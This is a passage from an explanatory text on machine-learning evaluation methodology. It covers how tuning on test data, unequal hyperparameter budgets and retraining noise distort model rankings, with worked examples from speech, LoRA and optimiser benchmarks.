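Fregonara and colleagues measured how choosing configurations on the test set affects the ranking of models. They used five benchmarks, with eight models on each. MNIST-1D is a one-dimensional variant of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs. In the other three, models judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

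For each model, the researchers split the data at random, drew 30 random configurations and trained a network with each. They picked the best of the 30 networks twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, and compared the test accuracies of the two picks. They ran this procedure 30 times, with new splits and configurations each time, and trained 5 × 8 × 30 × 30 = 36,000 networks in total.

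Selecting on test data raised the average score of all 40 models. The table shows the gains in percentage points and how many models overtook another as a result.

| Benchmark | Gain from selecting on test data | Overtook when only that model was selected on test data | Overtook when all models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
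| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| All five | | 18 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

On RTE, for instance, the language model BERT-base ranked fifth, with an accuracy of 67.85%, when runs were selected on validation data. Selecting its run on test data raised its accuracy to 69.60%, enough for third place if the other models kept their validation-selected scores. When all eight models' runs were selected on test data, BERT-base was fifth again.

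The two models that still overtook another model were only 0.30 and 0.14 points behind it under validation selection, much less than the standard deviations between repeats (1.34 and 0.88 points). The top model did not change on any of the five benchmarks.

Fregonara and colleagues also tested their selected CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected photographs. The test-selected networks averaged 86.12% and the validation-selected ones 86.16%, so the small gain from test selection had disappeared. Selecting networks directly on the new photographs gave 86.55%, a score that was inflated again because the same photographs were used for both selection and testing.

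The five tuned speech models on each task had the same number of configurations and the same test set, so their scores probably rose by similar amounts. Their order could still be wrong where scores are nearly tied, as among the top three on five classes.

This reassurance does not apply to comparisons between a tuned speech model and one of the 38 others. Those comparisons resemble the case in which 18 of 40 models overtook a rival, but they are even more unequal, because the disadvantaged rivals in the experiment had still been chosen from 30 configurations on validation data, whereas the 38 speech models had one configuration each.

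Some features of the experiment limit how far its result applies:

- **Search method.** Random search ignores earlier results. A search that used each test score to decide what to try next could fit the test set more closely. The speech grid was fixed in advance, so this limit matters less there.
- **Equal budgets.** Every model had 30 configurations, so the experiment does not measure the effect of giving one model 18 runs and another model one.
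- **Averaging.** The counts of overtaking models come from averages over 30 repeats, but most studies run their search only once. In a single repeat, between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models changed order on average, even when all models were selected on test data. Chance was a bigger problem, since two validation-based rankings from different repeats disagreed on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.
- **Similar validation and test data.** Both came from the same pool and were equally large. In the speech benchmark they come from different schools and the validation set is tiny, so the two sets would probably disagree more about which configuration is best.

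The gains also differed between models. On RTE, the weakest model gained 2.81 points and the strongest 1.26. The ranking stayed the same because their scores were far enough apart, which may not be true of the leaders in a close comparison.

### When the validation set picks the wrong configuration

Selecting the best run on validation data keeps the test score unbiased, but noise in the validation scores can lead to choosing a poor configuration. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied how often a search ends with a worse configuration than one it had already found.

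At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the test error of the current incumbent minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far. If the first configuration has a test error of .30, a later incumbent has .25 and the final one has .27, the overtuning is .02. Dividing by the largest improvement during the search, .05, gives a relative overtuning of .4, so the search lost 40% of what it had gained. A relative overtuning above 1 means that the final configuration has a higher test error than the first.

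Schneider and colleagues computed this relative value for seven public collections of past searches, which cover many datasets and learning algorithms. They left out the 38.5% of searches that improved the test score by less than .001, because dividing by such small gains is unstable. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative value below .1. But in about 10% the value was above 1, meaning the search ended with a worse test score than it started with.

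Three of the collections showed very little overtuning. In two others, more than half of the searches had some, and more than 15% ended up worse than they began.

To find out why, the researchers analysed 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations each, on datasets with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Cross-validation splits the training data into several parts and trains once for each part, holding that part out for validation. Five rounds of fivefold cross-validation cut the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single split, and having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut them by 47%. The odds rose as the search went on but eventually levelled off. They were about five times as high for CatBoost as for a simple linear model.

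These figures come from long searches on tabular data, so they can't be applied directly to a grid of 18 speech runs. A short search leaves less room for overtuning, but two children are a very small validation set, however many recordings they made. If Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had used those two children to choose the configuration, the selection would not have inflated the reported scores, but some of the chosen configurations might have been poor.

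### Tuned and default language models

A similar problem arises when researchers tune the instructions given to a language model and compare the result with the default instructions. The model's weights stay the same, so scores don't vary from retraining, but a set of instructions can still suit the test questions by chance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting overstatement the winner's curse.

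One study tuned 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using two search methods and four budgets, which gave 176 comparisons between a tuned model and its default version. Each search produced a shortlist of candidates. Researchers usually score every candidate on one set of questions and report the highest score.

Their alternative, SIREN, splits the questions at random into two halves. It uses scores on one half to weight the candidates, giving higher weights to higher scores, and measures the weighted average performance on the other half. SIREN repeats this with ten splits and averages the results. The researchers judged both methods against a reference score calculated from 100,000 splits under the same weighting rule.

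| Questions and search method | Best-of score above the reference, points | Best-of report right about tuned or default | SIREN right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

In one mathematics comparison, the model Yi-1.5 scored .196 with its default instructions. The reference was slightly lower, at .193, although the best-of report gave .214, which looks like a clear improvement.

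This makes the best-of report look worse than it is, because the reference follows SIREN's weighting rule, which hardly favours the best candidate. Two candidates scoring .40 and .30 would get weights of about 52% and 48%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and choosing the best candidate should beat it even without luck.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the performance on fresh data that it was meant to estimate. The average error was 0.22 points for the best-of report and 0.24 for SIREN, and both correctly identified whether tuned or default was better in 165 of the 176 comparisons. Most of the gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points therefore comes from using the shortlist differently, and little of it from inflation. The correction may matter more when there are many candidates and few test questions. In the researchers' simulations, the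 best-of score became more inflated as the number of candidates grew.

### Intervals that include retraining

How much scores vary between runs depends on the model and the data. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image architectures on three datasets, 50 times each. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points, and both extremes came from the same architecture on different datasets.

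Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but small differences take many runs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 2 × (2.8 × s / d)² runs per model. With s at .01, that is about 4 runs for a difference of .02, 16 for .01, and 175 for .003, which was CNN14's lead after screening on two classes.

Huang tried to save runs by using early validation losses to explain some of the variation. This narrowed most intervals by a few per cent with 50 runs per model, but widened all nine with 10 runs.

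Much of the variation between runs may have little to do with the quality of the trained networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that, for networks trained to convergence, the variance of true error rates is about 20 times smaller than the variance of error rates on a test set. A run that does unusually well was mostly lucky with those test examples and should do about as well as the other runs on new data. This would not apply to the failed speech runs, where some networks were much worse than others.

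Bootstrap intervals like those in the speech benchmark measure only the variation from the choice of test examples. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) notes that all its final networks used the same seed and that a network trained with another seed could score outside the published interval. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes a bootstrap that accounts for variation from both the seeds and the test examples.

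A simpler way is to add the two variances. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, trains with three seeds and uses

SE² = V + s² / 3,

where SE is the standard error of the average score, V is the bootstrap variance from resampling the test data and s² is the variance between seeds. On the two-class speech task, the published intervals imply a bootstrap standard error of about .0056. If s were .01, three runs would give a standard error of .0080, and ten runs .0064.

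The study uses a t distribution for its intervals, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from a few runs. With this method, the 95% interval for the speech example would be about ±.035 with three runs and ±.015 with ten, compared with ±.011 when retraining noise is ignored. Three runs are better than one but too few to estimate s well.

What the bootstrap resamples also matters. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents in beach videos, resamples its 71 test videos instead of single frames, because a model tends to succeed or fail on a whole video. In speech, the equivalent would be to resample children rather than recordings. A model that handles one child's voice badly will probably make errors on many of that child's recordings, so treating each recording as independent can make the interval too narrow.

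None of these intervals corrects for selection. A wider interval around the best of 18 scores is still centred on a number that is too high.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares ways to correct the selection for the five leaders on one of the children's speech tasks, where the grid search took 90 runs.

| Remedy | Total runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on half the test children, report on the other half, then swap | 90 | Each choice uses less data |
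| Rerun each chosen configuration with five new seeds | 115 | The configuration may still suit these test children unusually well |
| Choose by fivefold cross-validation, then use the test set once | 455 | Five times the computation |
| Nested fivefold cross-validation | 2,275 | About 25 times the computation, and no official test set |
| Collect a fresh test set | 90 | New recordings and labels |

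Swapping the halves needs only the saved predictions of the 18 networks. Each child counts once towards the final score, using a configuration chosen on the other half. The two halves may lead to different configurations, in which case the average describes the tuning procedure rather than a single configuration. Holding out part of the tuning data as a separate selection set is riskier. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier study in which this made the final models worse because it left less data for the search.

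Rerunning the chosen configuration and averaging only the new runs removes the luck of the winning run. With five new runs and an s of .01, the remaining standard error from retraining is about .0045. The configuration may still have been chosen because it happens to suit the test set, so rerunning works best combined with selection on data other than the test set.

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search inside each of several outer splits. With five outer and five inner splits, each model needs 5 × (5 × 18 + 1) = 455 runs. The result measures how well the whole tuning procedure performs on children whose data it has not used. However, using nested cross-validation on the speech benchmark would mean giving up the official division between schools, and therefore the comparison with the 2009 results.

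A fresh test set removes the inflation without further training, but its scores may not be comparable with the old ones. The eight networks that Fregonara and colleagues selected on validation data averaged 93.9% on their CIFAR-10 test sets but 86.2% on CIFAR-10.1, whose makers had tried to match the original photographs. Only the second and third networks swapped places in the ranking.

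## Comparing models that were tuned to different degrees

A model's score depends on both the model and how hard someone searched for good settings. If one model had a longer search than another, as the five tuned speech models did, the difference between their scores reflects both effects, and a significance test on the final scores can't separate them.

### Unequal comparisons in a two-phase table

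Comparing a tuned leader with an untuned model that missed the cut can be misleading. On two classes, w2v2-L-12-avd was .002 behind Whisper-base with one run each and .031 ahead after it alone was tuned, but nobody knows how much Whisper-base would have gained from tuning.

Comparing a tuned model with a figure from an older paper is risky for the same reason, and usually harder to check. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) looked at 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. They found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Readers of most of these papers therefore can't tell how much the models were tuned.

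Trends are a less obvious case. A plot of screening scores against year of publication looks fair, since every model had one run, but it is misleading if newer models gain more from tuning. Among the five models tuned on children's speech, the two speech transformers (w2v2-L-12-avd and Whisper-tiny) are the newest. Averaging the published scores by group gives:

| Task and phase | Two speech transformers | Three older models | Difference |
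|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, screening | .684 | .690 | −.006 |
| Two classes, tuned | .712 | .682 | +.030 |
| Five classes, screening | .396 | .409 | −.014 |
| Five classes, tuned | .451 | .422 | +.029 |

The newer models score worse than the older ones before tuning and better after it, on both tasks. Five models are far too few to establish a trend, but this reversal is a good reason to distrust any trend drawn from untuned scores. A plot of untuned scores against model size would have the same weakness if tuning improves large and small models by different amounts.

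Some unequal comparisons are still informative. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the model with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion. A win for the model with the larger budget may be due to the model, the budget or both. On five classes, HuBERT large scored .418 in its only run, while the LSTM's best score in 19 runs was .406. The difference in tuning can't explain HuBERT large's lead, but luck could, because .012 is a small gap for a single run.

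### The expected best score after n trials

Dodge and colleagues propose replacing the single best score with a curve that shows how good a model's best run is likely to be after one trial, two trials and so on. Let V be the validation score of one run with a randomly drawn configuration. With n independent draws, the probability that every score is at most v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, and the probability that every score is below v is P(V < v)ⁿ. The difference between them is the probability that the best score is exactly v. Multiplying by v and adding up over all the possible scores gives

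expected best after n trials = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

In an invented example, model A scores .60, .61 or .62 with equal probability, depending on the configuration drawn. Model B scores .40, .55 or .68, also with equal probability. With two trials, B's best score is .40 only if both draws give .40, which has probability 1/9. Both draws give at most .55 with probability 4/9, so the best score is .55 with probability 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9. The best score is .68 with the remaining probability, 5/9, so the expected best score is (1 × .40 + 3 × .55 + 5 × .68) / 9 = .606.

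| Trials per model | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .610 | .543 | A |
| 2 | .614 | .606 | A |
| 3 | .617 | .636 | B |
| 5 | .619 | .662 | B |
| 10 | .620 | .678 | B |

A is likely to perform better with one or two tuning trials, and B with three or more. A claim that either is better is incomplete without the number of trials.

A two-phase comparison that can tune only one model would probably miss B. With one run each, B beats A only if its run scores .68, so A is selected for tuning two times out of three. In those cases, the final table would show A at about .62 after tuning and B at .40 or .55 untuned, although B would reach .68 with the same search.

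### Estimating the curve from real runs

In practice the probabilities are unknown, so Dodge and colleagues estimate P(V ≤ v) as the share of runs in an ordinary random search that scored v or less. This takes no extra training, because the runs already exist.

The estimate is too low on average, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The formula effectively draws n scores from the list with replacement, so it can draw the same poor run twice when a real search would have tried something new. Their correction averages over all sets of n different runs. With N runs sorted from worst to best, the j-th score gets the weight

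C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the sets of n runs in which the j-th is the best.

The correction can change which model ranks first. In the example above, the three possible scores and their probabilities were known, so the original formula was exact. Suppose instead that each model's three scores came from three runs. For two trials, the corrected estimate is .617 for A and .637 for B, which already puts B ahead, while the uncorrected estimate still puts A ahead.

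Tang and colleagues found a similar error in simulations based on real results from document classification. With 25 runs per model, the uncorrected curve wrongly placed a simple network above an LSTM when n was between 20 and 25. They also tested bootstrap intervals for the expected best score. With 50 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. The right-hand end of such a curve, where n approaches the number of runs, is therefore unreliable.

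The corrected formula also works for a grid. Applying it to one speech model's 18 scores would give the average best score from n configurations picked at random from the grid. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues could have published curves of this average against n for the five leaders without another run. The curves would still be biased upward because they use the best of several noisy scores.

### Budgets at which the winner changes

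Dodge and colleagues gave logistic regression and a convolutional network 50 random trials each on a five-class task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. With fewer than about 10 trials, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy. With more trials the network overtook it, and its best run reached 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression. Stopping after five trials would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

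In their experiments with ELMo, a pretrained network that represents each word in its context, the best model changed twice as the search budget grew. On two-class sentiment classification, simple word vectors did best with less than two hours of search, ELMo with frozen weights did best between roughly six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo did best with ten days. An earlier study had recommended freezing the weights, which was right for a mid-sized budget.

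The same curves can be used to estimate roughly how much tuning it takes to reach a published score. For four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, matching the reported accuracy in expectation took between 2 random trials, for a word-overlap baseline, and 20, for the newly proposed model. For BiDAF, a question-answering network, it took 55 trials, or about 18 days on a graphics card. The original researchers may well have needed fewer, since they could rely on experience instead of random draws. But comparing the result of a single BiDAF training run with the published figure is still very unequal.

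Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) applied expected-best curves to optimisers in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*. They used nine tasks, including image classification, text prediction and sentiment analysis, with budgets of up to 100 random trials. For each optimiser, they tested some versions with most settings fixed and others in which they searched over all the settings.

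On the classification tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate gave better average results than tuning all its settings until the budget reached about 16 trials. On film-review sentiment, tuning only the learning rate had about a .8 probability of being the best choice at small budgets, but tuning all the settings tended to do better beyond 50 trials. On two other tasks, the 100-class image set CIFAR-100 and character-by-character text prediction, versions of SGD became the better choice at larger budgets.

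Averaged over all nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to be best at every budget. The SGD versions were about 20% behind it at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones, while fully tuned Adam came within 2–3%. This agrees with Google's advice to tune only Adam's learning rate when trials are scarce. But the result depends on the ranges searched, which Teja S and colleagues derived from good runs on the benchmark's own tasks. A user with a new problem would know less about which ranges to search.

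### Tunability

A curve describes the whole search. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, summarise it with one number for each algorithm and dataset:

tunability = error with the default configuration − error with the best configuration for that dataset.

Tunability is averaged over datasets. It is closely related to the tuning gain in a two-phase comparison, where the shared configuration serves as the default. However, tunability refers to expected error, whereas a tuning gain also includes chance variation between individual runs.

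The researchers studied six algorithms on 38 two-class datasets. They used about 500,000 runs for most algorithms to train a random forest that predicts the scores of untried configurations. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every positive example ranks above every negative one. The first column of results uses the software's defaults, and the second uses the single configuration with the best average result across the datasets.

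| Algorithm | Tunability from the software's defaults | Tunability from the better defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (regularised linear model) | .069 | .024 |
| Support vector machine | .056 | .042 |
| XGBoost | .043 | .014 |
| Decision tree | .038 | .012 |
| Nearest neighbours | .031 | .006 |
| Random forest | .010 | .006 |

The nearest-neighbour method seemed to need tuning mainly because its default was poor for these datasets. Raising the number of neighbours from 7 to 30 removed most of the potential gain from tuning. The support vector machine kept three quarters of its tunability, which suggests that its best settings differ from one dataset to the next. The figures in the second column are slightly too low, because Probst and colleagues chose the better defaults on the same datasets. In cross-validation, the elastic net's figure was .037 instead of .024.

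A large gain in a tuning phase can likewise mean either that a model is sensitive to its settings or only that the shared configuration suited it badly. Tunability also doesn't measure how good a model is. Teja S and colleagues make this objection with an imaginary optimiser that has zero tunability because it performs equally badly at every setting.

Even a better default can perform poorly on some tasks. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight large tasks with 100 configurations of each of four optimisers. For each configuration, they found the task on which it fell furthest behind the best configuration for that task. Even the most broadly useful configuration of NadamW, a relative of Adam, was 16.9% worse than the best on some task, and the equivalent gap for SGD with classical momentum was 23.9%.

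### Gains that disappeared with tuned baselines

Researchers who retune older models have often found that a reported advance came largely from better tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from language modelling. Melis and colleagues retested two architectures that had seemed to improve on the LSTM, and found that their advantage came from more careful tuning. When all the models were tuned by the same procedure, the standard LSTM performed best. Dodge and colleagues report that the LSTM received 1,500 rounds of automated search on one standard text collection.

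In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues ran a large random search on several kinds of generative adversarial network, which learn to produce realistic images. With enough trials and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat an early version of the method.

In *Everyone's a Winner!* (2023), Shehzad and Jannach showed how easily unequal tuning can create a winner. They compared tuned versions of seven recent recommendation models with untuned rivals, and could make each of the seven look like the state of the art. They made the comparisons unequal on purpose, so their results don't show how often researchers have published such comparisons.

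Dahl and colleagues list several disputes of this kind about optimisers. For example, researchers had introduced LARS and LAMB as necessary for very large batches. Later work found that, after suitable tuning, SGD with a standard form of momentum matched LARS's training speed on ResNet-50 at batch sizes of up to 32,768.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten optimisers for language-model pretraining on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each optimiser separately. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. The paper also found that rankings could reverse during training as the learning rate fell, so a comparison halfway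 through could pick the wrong optimiser.

For *There Are No Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Brigato and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks with leading architectures on 14 datasets. They found that small changes to the experimental set-up or the error measure were enough to undermine the impression that each new model improved on the last.

### LoRA variants at different learning rates

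The most detailed recent evidence concerns LoRA, a way to fine-tune large language models by training relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank r. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. Many researchers have proposed variants that initialise A and B differently, change how they are combined or adjust the optimiser.

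Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on LoRA variants. Forty-six of them used a fixed learning rate, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank. Lee and colleagues then retested nine variants and ordinary LoRA with a wide range of learning rates.

The table shows part of their results for Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. The batch size is 64, the rank is 128 and each figure is the average accuracy of three runs. DoRA separates the size of a weight update from its direction, and the other three variants change the starting values of A and B.

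| Method | Rate .0002 | Rate .00063 | Rate .0011 | Best of 12 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 17.5% | 20.5% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| DoRA | 17.7% | 20.8% | 19.9% | 20.8% |
| Init[AB] | 17.9% | 21.0% | 19.3% | 21.0% |
| MiLoRA | 19.6% | 19.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| PiSSA | 20.7% | 19.1% | 15.5% | 20.7% |

PiSSA beats LoRA by 3.1 points at a shared learning rate of .0002 but loses by 4.3 at .0011. When each method uses its own best rate, PiSSA leads by only 0.2 points, and the standard deviation between runs is about 0.8 for both. A comparison at a single fixed rate could therefore have shown a clear win for either method.

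Curvature explains much of the difference in learning rates. Suppose that near a minimum, the loss along one direction is λx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a step of SGD with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If η is above 2/λ, each step lands further from the minimum than the last. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for all the others.

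On the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, Lee and colleagues measured a maximum curvature for PiSSA about ten times that of LoRA at the start of training. PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower than LoRA's, as the simple theory predicts. For two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to 100 times LoRA's, but the best learning rate was only about 18 times lower. Curvature therefore helps in choosing where to start the learning-rate search, but the search is still necessary.

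On Qwen3, the best accuracies of the ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. In tests of LoRA and four variants on larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, the range reached 1.8 points. These differences are much smaller than the improvements of 10% and 37% that earlier papers had claimed, but they don't prove that all the methods are equal. Some small differences also depended on rank. PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 or less but led by about 0.3 points at rank 256.

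*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports the same pattern from a sweep of eight learning rates. At the lowest rate, 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on a set of school mathematics problems and ordinary LoRA scored 52.82%. LoRA-GA's starting gradients are about 100 times larger, so it can learn at a rate that hardly changes ordinary LoRA. Gains like this often disappeared over the full sweep, but someone who has to use a low learning rate would still benefit from the 11-point difference.

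### Advantages that survived equal tuning

Some improvements remain even against better baselines. Lee and colleagues cite LoRA-One, another variant that changes the starting values, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough sweep of learning rates. Lee and colleagues did not retest it. Wen and colleagues' speed-ups also remained after separate tuning, although they shrank as models grew.

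A competition provides stronger evidence, because every entrant has an incentive to make their method work. AlgoPerf is a contest for training algorithms, each made up of an optimiser, a learning-rate schedule, regularisation and rules for tuning. Entrants can't change the networks or the hardware, and the winner is the algorithm that trains a range of networks to a target error fastest. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. The winning entry used Distributed Shampoo and was on average about 28% faster than the NadamW baseline, with the same number of tuning trials.

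Unlike Adam, Shampoo uses information about how the gradients of different weights vary together. Researchers had long disagreed about whether this was worth the extra computation. A 2022 study cited by Dahl and colleagues found that better tuning practically eliminated the advantage of such methods over simpler ones on one standard test problem. The competition covered eight larger tasks and measured elapsed time, so it is better evidence of a general advantage. But Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight, and it won mainly because it trained most of the networks reliably.

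### What "equal tuning" can mean

Giving every model **the same number of trials** is the simplest rule, but it ignores the extra time that each trial of a large model takes. In the film-review comparison, a trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the convolutional network on a graphics card, so all 50 trials of logistic regression took as long as two trials of the network. Equal trials also favour models with few hyperparameters, because the same number of trials covers their search space more densely.

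**Equal computation.** A time limit accounts for differences in computing time between models, but it makes the result depend on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that a custom routine for LSTMs made training on one speech task about twice as fast. The choice between limiting trials and limiting time doesn't always matter. Teja S and colleagues repeated their comparison of optimisers with computing time as the budget and found almost exactly the same pattern. But optimisers differ little in computing time per update, while the 43 speech models differ enormously.

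**Equal search space.** Giving every model the same list of values is fair only if the list includes good values for each, and the best learning rates for LoRA variants can differ by a factor of 18. A very wide range avoids excluding any model's best value but wastes trials. Dahl and colleagues measured this by tuning AdamW in two search spaces, a narrow one inside a broad one. The broad space could not be worse with an unlimited budget, but with 20 trials the narrow space gave better typical results on all eight tasks. On one image task, the error was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the broad one. The choice of search space can therefore weaken a baseline even when every model gets the same number of trials.

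**Equal human effort.** A narrow search space works because someone already knows where the good values are. Dodge and colleagues note that researchers usually can't measure how much past experience has gone into the ranges for a popular model. A well-known architecture therefore benefits from years of earlier tuning. A new one may have a different advantage, because its inventors know it well and have less reason to work on the baselines. Dahl and colleagues add that someone who tries 1,000 methods on a few tasks may find one that works "without much tuning", even though searching among the methods was itself a form of tuning.

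A comparison can also mislead when the tuning budgets are equal but the goals differ. Dahl and colleagues tuned ResNet-50 twice with the same 100 configurations, once for runs of 186,666 updates and once for runs of 233,333. The same configuration won both times, and the errors after retraining were nearly identical, at 22.4% to 23.0%. But the shorter run reached that level with 20% fewer updates, because its learning rate fell sooner. If researchers compared a new method that was as fast as the shorter run with a published result from the longer one, they would report a speed-up that came only from the difference in goals.

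The speech benchmark gave its five leading models on each task the same number of tuning trials and the same search space. It did not equalise computation, and could not equalise the experience behind each model. These choices are reasonable for finding which of the five does best in that grid.

### The tuning rules of AlgoPerf and MLPerf

AlgoPerf counts the search space as part of the algorithm. Under the rules that Dahl and colleagues proposed, each entrant submits one search space for all tasks, and the organisers draw 20 configurations from it for each task. They record the fastest configuration's time to reach the validation target, repeat the whole search five times and take the median. An algorithm that does well only in a small part of its search space will often miss the target, so entrants who know how to tune their own method have an advantage.

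The first competition reduced the number of trials from 20 to five. Each entry therefore needed 350 runs: five trials, repeated five times, on 14 training tasks (including altered versions of some tasks, to test robustness). The 11 entries, including the baseline, took 3,850 runs in total, compared with the 15,400 that the original rule would have required.

A small budget can make a target much harder to reach. The organisers had set the target for ResNet-50 by running 200 trials for each of four algorithms. With five trials, only one of the 11 entries reached it reliably. Several others, including the baseline, reached it in some repetitions and narrowly missed it in the rest. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the search space used to set the target may also have been unusually good for this well-studied network.

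A separate part of the contest allows no outside tuning. Entrants may adjust settings during training, but the time this takes counts towards their result. Their time limit is three times the normal one. The winner, a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, was about 10% faster than the baseline from the part that allows outside tuning, on the seven tasks that both completed. Tuning that baseline had taken five machines running different configurations in parallel.

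MLPerf, which compares hardware and software by how long they take to train a given network to a given quality, restricts tuning more directly. Under the early rules described in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), every entrant in the closed division trained the same network and could change only certain hyperparameters. For the translation transformer, these were the batch size, the learning rate, the length of the initial warm-up and the choice between two versions of Adam. An open division allowed other networks and training methods.

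The restriction is meant to avoid penalising entrants who lack the resources for extensive searches. Mattson and colleagues also describe "hyperparameter borrowing", in which an entrant who has already submitted may adopt a competitor's settings and resubmit without changing anything else. Borrowing improved several results in the first two rounds, even when the two entrants used different kinds of processor.

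Borrowing settings works because everyone trains the same network. It would be a poor way to equalise tuning between different models, because one model's best setting can make another perform worse, as with PiSSA and LoRA. AlgoPerf's approach carries over more easily. Each speech model could have its own range of learning rates, chosen in advance from other datasets, and the same number of trials within that range.

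### Should hard-to-tune models score lower?

Someone who trains a model on new data also has to tune it. Teja S and colleagues argue that an optimiser that performs well after little tuning is more useful than one that performs best only after a careful search. Comparing peak scores hides how much tuning each optimiser needed. It also favours laboratories with large budgets, which can find narrow ranges of good settings that others would miss.

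One argument against penalising models that need more tuning is that the tuning may only need to be done once. If a company tunes a speech recogniser for a month and millions of people then use it, its final quality matters far more than the month of tuning. A penalty also partly reflects how much researchers currently know about tuning the model. Most of the nearest-neighbour method's apparent need for tuning disappeared once researchers knew a better default, and a new architecture may seem hard to tune only because nobody has found good settings for it yet. For a scientific question about what an architecture can learn, ease of tuning is irrelevant. Penalising Mamba for its narrow range of learning rates would have preserved the mistaken belief that it couldn't solve the recall task.

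Combining quality and ease of tuning into a single score means resolving this disagreement with arbitrary weights. Teja S and colleagues propose a weighted average of the best scores after 1, 2, …, T trials, with weights proportional to T − t, where t is the number of trials so far. With T = 5, the weights are .4, .3, .2, .1 and 0. For the invented models above, A gets .613 and B gets .591, even though B is ahead after five trials, by .662 to .619. Publishing the whole curve avoids the choice of weights and lets readers look up the result for the number of trials they can run.

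## Other ways to divide the same number of training runs

On each of the children's speech tasks, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 43 runs for screening and 90 for tuning five models. They could instead have used the 133 runs to run a small search for every model, to eliminate models in several smaller steps, or to decide after each result which model to try next. The choice affects which model ranks first and what conclusions the finished table can support.

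### Three configurations for every model

Giving each of the 43 models three configurations takes 129 runs. All three could use Adam and a batch size of 4, with learning rates of .00001, .0001 (the shared configuration) and .001. The speech transformers that failed in screening would probably train at the lowest rate, and any model that had learned too slowly would get a higher one.

This plan would produce 43 tuning gains per task instead of five, including gains for models with poor screening scores. Researchers could check whether newer or larger models gain more, which is impossible when only the leaders are tuned.

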